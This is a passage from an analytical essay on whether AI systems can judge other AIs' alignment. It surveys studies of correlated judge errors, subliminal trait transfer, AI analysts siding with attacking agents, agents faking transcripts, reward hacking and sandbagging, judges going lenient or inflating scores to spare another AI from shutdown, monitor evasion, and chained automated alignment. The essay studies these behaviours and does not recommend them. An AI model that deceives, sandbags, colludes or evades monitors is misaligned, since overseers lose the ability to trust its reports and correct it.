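2. AI judges share the errors of the AI systems they judge.
3. Nobody can detect shared errors from the judges' own scores.
4. Humans don't share those errors.
5. So verdicts on whether an AI is aligned must stay with humans.

Human verdicts on alignment serve only as evidence here, so shared failure modes can justify reserving those verdicts for humans in principle only if every possible AI judge, not just those available today, would err along with the systems it judges.

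Requiring that a judge share none of the agent's errors is sensible but too strict. Suppose an agent gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong, and a judge also makes 10 mistakes in 100. If the judge's mistakes are random, it lets through about one of the agent's ten errors. If they fall on exactly the tasks the agent got wrong, it lets through all ten, although it is still 90% accurate. A judge that shares half of the agent's errors still catches the other half.

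*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when one model's answers were used to grade other models, the judge overrated models weaker than itself. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models in all. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

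The 33% baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to favor certain options. GPT-4.1 still shared wrong answers with two Claude models more often than chance would explain. The excess was not significant for a third Claude model, Opus 4.7, but there were only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 got wrong.

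Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure similar to Cohen's kappa:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how much two models agree and c_exp is how much two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Among models of similar ability from different developers, κ rose with ability, so the better models made more similar mistakes.

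Goel et al. also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) meas ures shared error in forecasting, using probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 is built into the method, which defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance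 of heads, their errors are always identical, though neither has done anything wrong. The real gap may be smaller unless the human figure was calculated in the same way.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general benchmark, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a safety benchmark they were right about 71% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.60. These models are now old, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra may differ, but the similarity in errors evidently didn't disappear as the judges improved.

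The overlap between models' errors also varies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, and 0.90 within a cluster of other models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and there Claude and Gemini models were the most alike of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. How much two models' errors overlap seems to depend heavily on the questions, so it is hard to believe that all AI judges must share their errors on every subject.

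### Traits that pass between related models

Wrong answers on a benchmark aren't the same as bad goals, but there is some evidence that related models can share dispositions too, through subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it began to name owls as its favorite animal. The preference transferred when both models started from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 produced the numbers for a Qwen model.

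In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a harmless preference for owls. They trained one model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a second model on number sequences the first had generated. The second model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. They also steered a model to cheat at chess by hacking the game, then trained other models on numbers it generated. Those models tried to hack in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before the training.

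So if a developer builds its monitor from the same base model as its agents and trains it on their output, the monitor might pick up a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data. None of these experiments involved an AI judge, though, and researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of just a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, still found it when they fully retrained a very small model.

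They also disagree about whether the two models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated small models, but much less than between identical ones. When both models were the same, 97% of trained students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, compared with 19% when the models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Building the monitor from a different base model looks like an easy precaution, and it doesn't require a human.

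### What a panel of judges can't learn from its own scores

Averaging the scores of several AI judges removes the errors peculiar to each judge, but not the errors they all share (common-mode error).

Suppose there are J judges, each with errors of variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation r. Averaging adds up J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of rσ², then divides by J². The average error therefore has variance

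σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) / J

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent judges that would do as well:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

When r is 0.77, as in Spiro's study, three judges count as 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent judges. When r is 0.2, in the middle of the human range, they count as 3/1.4, or about 2.1. Adding more judges has a limited effect because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.3 when r is 0.77 and 5 when it is 0.2.

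Hossain and colleagues' three judges count as about 1.4 independent judges, and Kohli's nine, from seven model families, count as about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked.

To calculate r, someone has to know which verdicts are wrong. Spiro could wait for events to happen, and Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people. For a verdict on a new model's alignment, there may be no known correct answer to check against, and then no one can detect a common-mode error from the scores alone.

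Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this. They treat each judge's score, after calibration, as the true quality plus that judge's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error lower by the same amount, the scores would be exactly the same. For example, suppose three judges score two models for alignment out of ten:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | True value, case 1 | True value, case 2 |
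|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

In case 1, no judge is off by more than a point. In case 2, all three overrate model A and underrate model B by three to five points, and recommend the wrong model. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, so no one can tell from the scores alone which case they are in.

Selection makes the problem worse. If a developer produces K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement of its quality is at most

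√(2v log K)

plus any constant bias, where v bounds the spread of the panel's average error. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Adding judges reduces v only until the shared part of the error is all that remains, and the search can still exploit that part.

This result supports the claim that a group of judges can't detect the errors they all share, but the proof applies to human judges as well as machines. Three professors could have produced the same table, and nobody could tell from their scores whether they were all mistaken.

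The judges need an outside measure of quality. One imperfect measure isn't enough, because its noise looks just like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two measures with independent errors can solve this. They recommend measures that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel, neither of which has to be a person.

### Whether human errors are different

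The argument still depends on humans not sharing the errors of AI systems. A general reason to doubt this is that people's approval helped train those systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually through a second model that imitates their ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects human judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

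Wen and colleagues asked 35 people to check a model's answers about long passages, and ten students to check its computer programs. Training the model on a reward built from people's judgments of such answers hardly improved its accuracy, but people accepted 65% of its wrong answers about the passages, up from 41%. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. The students' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points. They had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, and the researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones, so it learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests.

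The models in this study were small and are now old, and the raters had only three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. More time would surely have helped. But at any model size, training that rewards human approval favors the errors people fail to notice, so the people who gave that approval are poorly suited to catching them. In this respect, a person is less independent of the model than a judge that played no part in its training.

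Models also learn from what people write. Spiro compared the biases of human forecasters and language models across five topics. Before ChatGPT's release, the human pattern resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases. The evidence is weak because it rests on only five data points (p = 0.053), and the resemblance disappeared for questions resolved after the release.

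In Kohli's study, panels of ten human answers counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine AI judges did. But the answer key was what most people had said, so the method can't detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes about a sentence. And even if people's errors differ from one another's, they may not differ from the errors of the AI being judged, which is what matters for the argument.

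People may well differ from AI judges in many relevant ways. They don't run on the same hardware, and a person reviewing an agent's work hasn't picked up the agent's hidden traits by training on a file of numbers. These differences are a good reason to include people on a panel today, but they don't show that human errors are independent of the agent's, much less that no future AI judge's errors could be.

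### A judge with something to gain

Even if AI judges do share errors, the argument has to explain why this matters more for alignment than for other subjects. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If shared errors make alignment verdicts undelegable, they should also rule out delegating résumé screening and forecasting. A better response for the firms is to use more varied ways of choosing applicants.

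If alignment verdicts are different from other judgments, it is because the judge may have a motive to get them wrong. A model usually gains nothing by misjudging a résumé, but a misaligned judge may aim to help another AI escape correction, and then its errors won't be random. Suppose it reviews 10,000 transcripts and misreports only the three in which an agent disabled its own monitoring. Its error rate would be 0.03%, and a test that contained no such transcripts would find no errors.

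The effective panel size doesn't capture this danger, because it assumes that a judge's errors on the test resemble its errors later. Dubiński and colleagues' French-speaking model would have seemed normal to anyone who tested it only with men's names. A judge with a motive might likewise behave well whenever it thinks someone knows the right answer. Only experiments can show whether current AI judges are lenient toward other AIs, but a developer has to consider the possibility before delegating anything to them.

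Motive makes alignment verdicts harder to delegate than most, but not uniquely so. A misaligned AI could have the same reason to approve faulty security software, or to mislead the people deciding whether to replace it. Humans can have conflicts of interest too, as when an employee whose bonus depends on a product launch has to judge whether the product is safe. Courts deal with this by asking a judge with a stake in the case to step aside, and they accept another human as the replacement.

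Alignment does seem special in one way, which is that a judge's own misalignment can corrupt its verdict. A judge that knows little chemistry can still honestly report that it is unsure about a chemical, but a judge with bad goals may not honestly report bad goals in another system. People therefore need some assurance about the judge first. But the reservation view excludes AI judges however good or honest they are, and a judge that wants the AI it examines to be safe has no such motive to lie. It is difficult to recognize such a judge, but people have the same difficulty with human judges.

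### Independence without humans

The main reply to the argument is that it shows a need for independence, and humans are only one source of it. A different AI model may be another. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the strongest models and small open-weight ones. Combining six strong judges with five small ones doubled the effective panel size, from 1.9 to 3.8.

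Judges need to be accurate as well as independent, since even a coin flip is independent. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was correct in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges alone. A human reviewer who knows nothing about the work may also make independent errors, but too many to improve the verdict.

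A proof checker is more reliable within its limits. It is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a fluent explanation can't get a false step accepted. If an AI claims that a program never writes to a certain file and supplies a formal proof, the checker can confirm the proof without sharing the AI's blind spots. Someone still has to state the claim formally, and nobody knows how to do that for "this model will never try to deceive its users".

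Physical outcomes don't depend on a model's opinion either. If an agent says it left the customer database alone, its report doesn't affect whether the database is intact. Outcomes are less useful for failures that only show up years later, or that nobody could repair. A capable system might also tamper with the instruments that record outcomes, so outcomes are independent evidence only while the system can't reach those instruments.

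Researchers might also read a model's internal activity, which could reveal what its words leave out. Anthropic's interpretability team is giving this kind of monitoring higher priority, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving practical problems.

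An older result shows one way such tools can fail. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple detector of this kind. It had separated good behavior from bad almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, scoring 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance. But it did no better than chance on errors that the team's own models had learned through ordinary training to hide from raters. Newer tools are far more advanced, but testing them only on planted faults carries the same risk. They also lose some of their independence if a related AI interprets the readings. There may be limits to what people can certify from a record of a model's internals, however good the readings become.

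A defender of the reservation view can fairly argue that each of these checks covers only part of alignment and that humans are needed for the rest, which is probably true at present. But on this argument, people belong on the panel because they notice things the other judges miss, and developers can measure whether they do. If an AI panel misses ten planted faults and human reviewers catch six of them, the reviewers are worth having. If the reviewers catch none of the ten that a later panel misses, they add nothing to the verdict, at least for faults like the planted ones.

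## How AI judges have done when the subject was another AI

How much a human reviewer still adds depends on what AI judges miss when they examine other AIs, and why. An unskilled judge may misread a long transcript no matter who produced it, and may accuse innocent agents as well as acquit guilty ones. A biased judge errs in the agent's favor, and its verdict changes if the same transcript seems to come from someone else or if the verdict won't affect the agent. A more capable judge should make fewer mistakes from lack of skill, but it could still be biased and might hide the bias better.

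### The analysts who took the agents' side

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people tried to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far more transcripts than they could read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to look for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to inspect. These agents often managed large teams of sub-agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

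The investigators tried to spot-check the results. But a single message or line of reasoning was hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the analysts' reports were long, hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to defer to the analysts a good deal.

Some of the mistakes they caught look like lack of skill. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Neither mistake obviously favored the agents under investigation.

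GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, a mistake that is harder to classify. One agent had submitted a malicious change to someone else's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the episode, and it replied that the first may have made too much of it, since other agents had approved the change.

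This could be favoritism toward a fellow AI, or the model may adopt the outlook of whatever it reads, in which case a human fraudster's emails would mislead it just as easily. METR also worried that the analysts had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. That fits the second explanation better, because making an attack look better organized does little to excuse the attackers.

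The investigators couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied. About 5% of the attacking agents were GPT-5.6 Sol itself (the rest were an unreleased research model), and reading about agents colluding might have given the analysts the idea of doing the same. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident that they would have. They also couldn't rule out that the attacking agents had altered some transcripts without leaving a trace, which human analysts would have had trouble detecting too. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, though all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

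METR's investigators believe, though they did not measure it, that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. But nobody had enough time to analyze most of the transcripts, so the realistic alternative to an unreliable AI analyst was to leave them unanalyzed.

### Half the findings

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called their work a "slop-vestigation". *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark for such investigations, based on a different incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Human researchers had published a report on that incident along with the logs. The benchmark's developers extracted 38 findings from the report, gave the logs to twelve models, and had Claude Fable 5.1 score each model's write-up, mainly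 by how many of the findings it covered.

The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5%, although in its longest runs the weaker Opus 4.8 took over partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it had trouble deciding what to report. When the developers asked for a longer report, its coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's.

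The human researchers would score 100% only because their report was the answer key. A model would get no credit for discovering something they had missed. The models were also limited to 3,000 words, about a third of the length of the human report.

The developers checked for bias as well. OpenAI's models seldom raised the possibility that the swarm came from inside an AI company, which looks suspiciously like loyalty. So the developers replaced "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" throughout the logs, and changed the agents' network addresses to match. OpenAI's models were still reluctant to name a lab, and the developers found no statistically significant sign that models protected their own. One reader wondered whether GPT-6 Astra had recognized its own writing style behind the new names. The developers thought this fairly unlikely, and put the chance of a cover-up at about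 5%. (It remains odd that OpenAI's best models missed a hypothesis that some weaker models raised.)

### Catching misconduct and counting it

An AI judge is easier to score when it only has to give a yes or no answer about each transcript. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,676 contained some kind of misbehavior and 1,014 did not.

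The collection focuses on reward hacking and sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. METR found 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking but none of sandbagging. To get examples of sandbagging, it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks in various ways, then had another model delete any mention of the instruction from Claude's written reasoning. In METR's own tests, the best AI judges caught 80% to 90% of the misbehavior while wrongly flagging 5% of the runs without any.

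Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and all the judges recognized this as cheating. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to do the audit, at least with METR's original instructions.

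The judges probably missed cases of sandbagging more because they lacked evidence than because they were unskilled or biased. METR found that judges needed to see an agent's written reasoning to detect sandbagging, but that it made little difference for reward hacking. Cheating usually shows up in the agent's code, while the poor answer left by an agent that holds back looks like an honest failure. A person with only the transcript would have the same difficulty, and METR thinks some sandbagging is impossible to detect from transcripts.

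These tests don't show how well people would have done, because the human labels were the answer key. For most of the sandbagging examples, METR also had the advantage of knowing which runs it had told to misbehave. It warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, and that a model sandbagging unprompted might be subtler.

Even so, a judge that misses a fifth of the cases can be good at estimating how common they are. Let π be the share of runs that involve misconduct, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags. Then it flags a share of all runs equal to

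q = πs + (1 − π)f

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 runs involve sandbagging, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.05. The judge flags 800 guilty runs and 4,950 innocent ones. To find the 800, people have to go through 5,750 transcripts, and they still never see the 200 that the judge missed. But anyone who knows s and f can work out how common sandbagging is without reading any of them:

π = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.01

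Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

The estimate depends on the judge's error rates, and when misconduct is rare, a small mistake in those rates can change it a lot. Someone who took the judge's false-alarm rate to be 4% when it was really 5% would conclude that 2.3% of these runs involved sandbagging, more than twice the true figure. Comparisons over time are more reliable, because if the judge's error rates stay the same, a rise in flags means a rise in misconduct. But agents that learned to hide their misconduct would lower s, making these comparisons unreliable too.

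*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies AI judges to 8,600 transcripts of real programming work. In a public set of 4,990 transcripts, the judges gave about 95 (1.9%) a severe verdict for monitor evasion, which means weakening a review process without the user's permission. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 250 such verdicts, so the actual rate must have been lower. But even a 1% rate would account for about half of the 95.

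Judges like these are already worth using to check whether a new model cheats more than the last one, but they aren't good enough to certify that a model never sabotages anything. Having people review the flagged cases doesn't solve this, because the reviewers wouldn't see any sabotage the judges didn't flag.

### When a judge knows what depends on its verdict

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied what the judges were told would happen to the tested model after the verdict, which none of the tests above did. They asked three open-weight models to label 1,520 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful. Each judge assessed every response four times: once with no mention of consequences, and once each after reading that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent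 removal, and that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

The judges became more lenient. In the most extreme case, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when it mentioned the release. The average shift across the two safety datasets was about three percentage points. A keyword search of 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences, so a person checking them would have had no warning of the shift.

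The details do not fit well with the idea that the judges were protecting a fellow AI. The warning of permanent removal had the smallest average effect of the three statements. The drop to 23.3% came from the statement about release, which made the same judge slightly stricter on borderline responses from the other safety dataset. Some of the leniency made the verdicts more accurate. Without any mention of consequences, one judge wrongly called 10% of plainly safe responses in one dataset unsafe, and each of the three statements reduced this to 7.3%.

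This looks more like a general reluctance to say "unsafe" when the occasion seems important. The experiment can't settle this, because the comparison prompt contained no extra statement. An equally solemn sentence about something irrelevant might have had the same effect.

Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found stronger evidence of partiality. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) reports their finding that models sometimes inflate another AI's scores to prevent its shutdown.

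Developers can reduce the problem by not telling an AI judge whom it is judging or what depends on the verdict, but this will work less well as judges get better at guessing both. People may well go easier on a colleague whose job is at stake, too. Gupta and colleagues didn't give human judges the same test, so their experiment doesn't show whether people or AI judges are swayed more.

### Judges that keep their own standard

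A judge can be impartial toward every agent and still apply the wrong standard. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI judges a written definition of unsafe content and then changed it. One new definition classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one classified even neutral mentions of sensitive subjects as unsafe, such as a request for self-harm support services.

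On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the original one, which suggests that they were applying the standard they learned in training.

Lack of understanding doesn't explain this. Most of the judges had no trouble with an absurd definition under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the two changed definitions but called the categories "1" and "2", with no mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. They also accepted new facts more readily than new standards. Explaining recent slang to them raised their scores by about 10%.

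Favoritism toward the AIs being judged doesn't explain the pattern either, because most of the texts were requests from human users, and the pattern was similar for AI responses. The judges may have favored their own idea of safety.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to set an alignment target and leave the checking to an AI. Suppose a crisis line wants its chatbot to talk frankly about self-harm, and writes a policy permitting it. A judge that ignores the policy will mark the chatbot down for doing what the crisis line asked. The people who run the crisis line have then lost control of a decision they meant to keep, and may not notice, because the judge's own standard agrees with the policy on most conversations.

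Alloula and colleagues used human labels as the standard and did not test human raters against the AI judges, so it is unclear how people would have coped with the changed definitions. Renaming the categories improved the results, which shows that the rigidity isn't fixed. One could build a judge that followed whatever definition it was given, though it might also follow a bad one.

### Judging research on alignment

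Developers would also like AI to judge alignment research, for example by deciding which of two proposed experiments to fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only labels they were strongly confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The estimate for human researchers is 77%, and guessing would get 50%.

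This is the clearest human lead in the record, though 92 pairs is a small sample. Someone who guessed would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.05

so 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing.

One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

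AI agents have done much better at finding remedies for known failures. At Anthropic, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, deception among them, in small open models. They measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it remained effective in Petri, a separate audit of a model's behavior over many turns of conversation.

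These results are compatible because the agents at Anthropic didn't need to know in advance which idea was good. They could try one, look at the score and try another, whereas the models on TASTE could only compare two written proposals. AI can already take over much of the search for remedies once someone has a trustworthy measure of the failure. The measure has to be very good, because a search will also find solutions that exploit its faults. The results from the separate audit and the larger model are therefore better evidence than the original scores.

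Whether people must always decide which research is worth doing is another matter. The TASTE labels record what researchers preferred, but a preferred experiment may turn out to be useless. Suppose that the labels pick the more useful proposal with probability h, that a model does so with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. The model then agrees with the labels with probability

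hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

If the labels are right 80% of the time, a 60% agreement rate means the model is right about 67% of the time, well behind the researchers. If the labels are right only 60% of the time, the same agreement rate means the model is always right.

The second case is far-fetched, since it would make Fable 5 infallible, but measuring agreement with researchers can't rule it out. Finding out would require running both experiments in many pairs. Until then, Fable 5's score is a reason to leave research priorities with people. It is no reason to think a better judge couldn't take them over, unless "worth doing" depends on what people choose to care about as well as on what the experiments would reveal.

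## Whether the chain of checking must end with a human

If an AI judge is to decide whether other systems are aligned, something has to check the judge. If another AI does the checking, it needs a check too, and so does whatever checks it. The chain can't go on forever, and two systems approving each other doesn't prove that either is reliable. So the chain has to stop somewhere, but it doesn't follow that it has to stop with a human.

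That doesn't follow yet. People misjudge AI systems too, so if every judge needs a check, a human judge needs one, and the chain continues past her. If some judges can do without a check, there has to be a reason why all of them are human. The chain might also end in something other than a judge. A cook who doubts her kitchen scale can put a one-kilogram weight on it, and nobody's opinion comes into it. (She may then start to doubt the weight, of course.)

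### Each system vouches for the next

One plan accepts the chain of checking and tries to extend it to stronger AIs. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just capable and trustworthy enough to help align them. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, takes this to mean an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this more modest system, and that they might manage to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence.

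Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe how such a chain would run. It requires a first system, Agent 0, that isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 helps to produce the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. Each step ends in an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

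If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps assess Agent N+2. The developer hopes that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before it, so that the earlier agent can still align it.

Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose that each agent has a 99% chance of being sound if all the earlier ones were, and that one unsound agent spoils everything after it. The chance that all twenty agents in a chain are sound is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a mostly sound agent might find and repair its own faults, but nobody knows whether alignment corrects itself in this way.

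Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain of checking can fail even if no agent deliberately sabotages it, because the research may contain mistakes that nobody notices. Developers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous model. An agent that misjudges this passes the mistake on to every later assessment that relies on its judgment.

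Combining the results can also lead to a wrong conclusion even when each result is right. Suppose ten papers each halve the odds that the next agent is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they cut the odds about a thousandfold. But suppose they all assume the same theory of how models behave, which has a one-in-ten chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent would produce equally good results. Then the ten papers together cut the odds only about tenfold.

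Human researchers make such mistakes too, and Bowkis and colleagues define the hardest tasks partly as those that humans systematically misjudge. But they expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Some would be too strange for a reviewer to look for, such as an agent naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Later experiments usually expose an error in physics, but an overoptimistic alignment assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the flaw.

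Carlsmith would therefore start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, automate as much of it as possible, and use the results to get better at judging the rest. The rest includes threat models and overall strategies, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about them. He sees that this plan could be circular if building the first trustworthy AI researcher took a great deal of this conceptual work and people needed AI help to do it, because the help would have to come from a system that wasn't yet trustworthy. He is cautiously optimistic that it won't take that much, just as building an AI that can do physics doesn't require doing much physics.

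People can study an agent even when they can't judge its arguments. Carlsmith suggests training it on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade, which would give evidence of how it will do on problems they can't. A scheming agent could pass every such test, so this approach depends heavily on ruling out scheming early.

The plan does not require people to stop taking part. Carlsmith distinguishes his milestone from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe and sound. But the plan uses human verdicts only as evidence, and the chain starts with them because people are the only judges available before Agent 0.

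### Two runs that leave the same record

In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (October 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues give a more formal reason to think that an AI system can't do all its own checking. They ask whether a system still serves the goal set by its principal, the person or institution authorized to set that goal. They call a departure from the goal "drift". The system's record, σ, contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. A monitor, M, reads the record and returns a verdict, M(σ).

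Their Proposition 1 concerns two possible runs that leave the same record, σ, although the system drifted in only one of them. The monitor receives σ both times, so it returns the same verdict for both runs and is wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help, because they can't distinguish the runs either.

Their example is a reference in a paper's bibliography. It has authors, a title, a journal and a year, and it looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Someone who reads only the bibliography can't tell, and has to search the literature. (The problem is real enough. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found a nonexistent reference in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026.)

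The supplement to the paper has an example closer to AI oversight. A principal tells a coding agent to update service A, but the agent can reach the service only through an alias. In one run the alias points to A, and in the other it points to B. The agent sees the same responses in both runs, and the log shows a successful update each time. Only information about where the alias points can distinguish the two runs.

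The proof is sound, but it gives no reason to prefer a human monitor. It applies to any monitor whose verdict depends only on the record, and Li and colleagues note that the monitor needn't even be something a computer could run. A professor who reads only the bibliography faces the same limit as a chatbot. The missing information doesn't have to come from a human either. If Z is some extra information, a correct verdict from σ and Z together is possible exactly when no two possible runs share both σ and Z but differ on drift. Z could be a library catalog, for example, which a program can search. The paper lists data, sensors and verifiers among the possible sources of this information.

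The result is also limited in scope. To apply it to a given deployment, someone has to show that two such runs are possible there, and Li and colleagues say that people having set the goal doesn't by itself establish this. Even then, the result rules out only a monitor that is never wrong. One that is very rarely wrong might be good enough for a bibliography, but hardly for a question where the purpose of checking is to catch the rare failure.

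### Certifying the whole future

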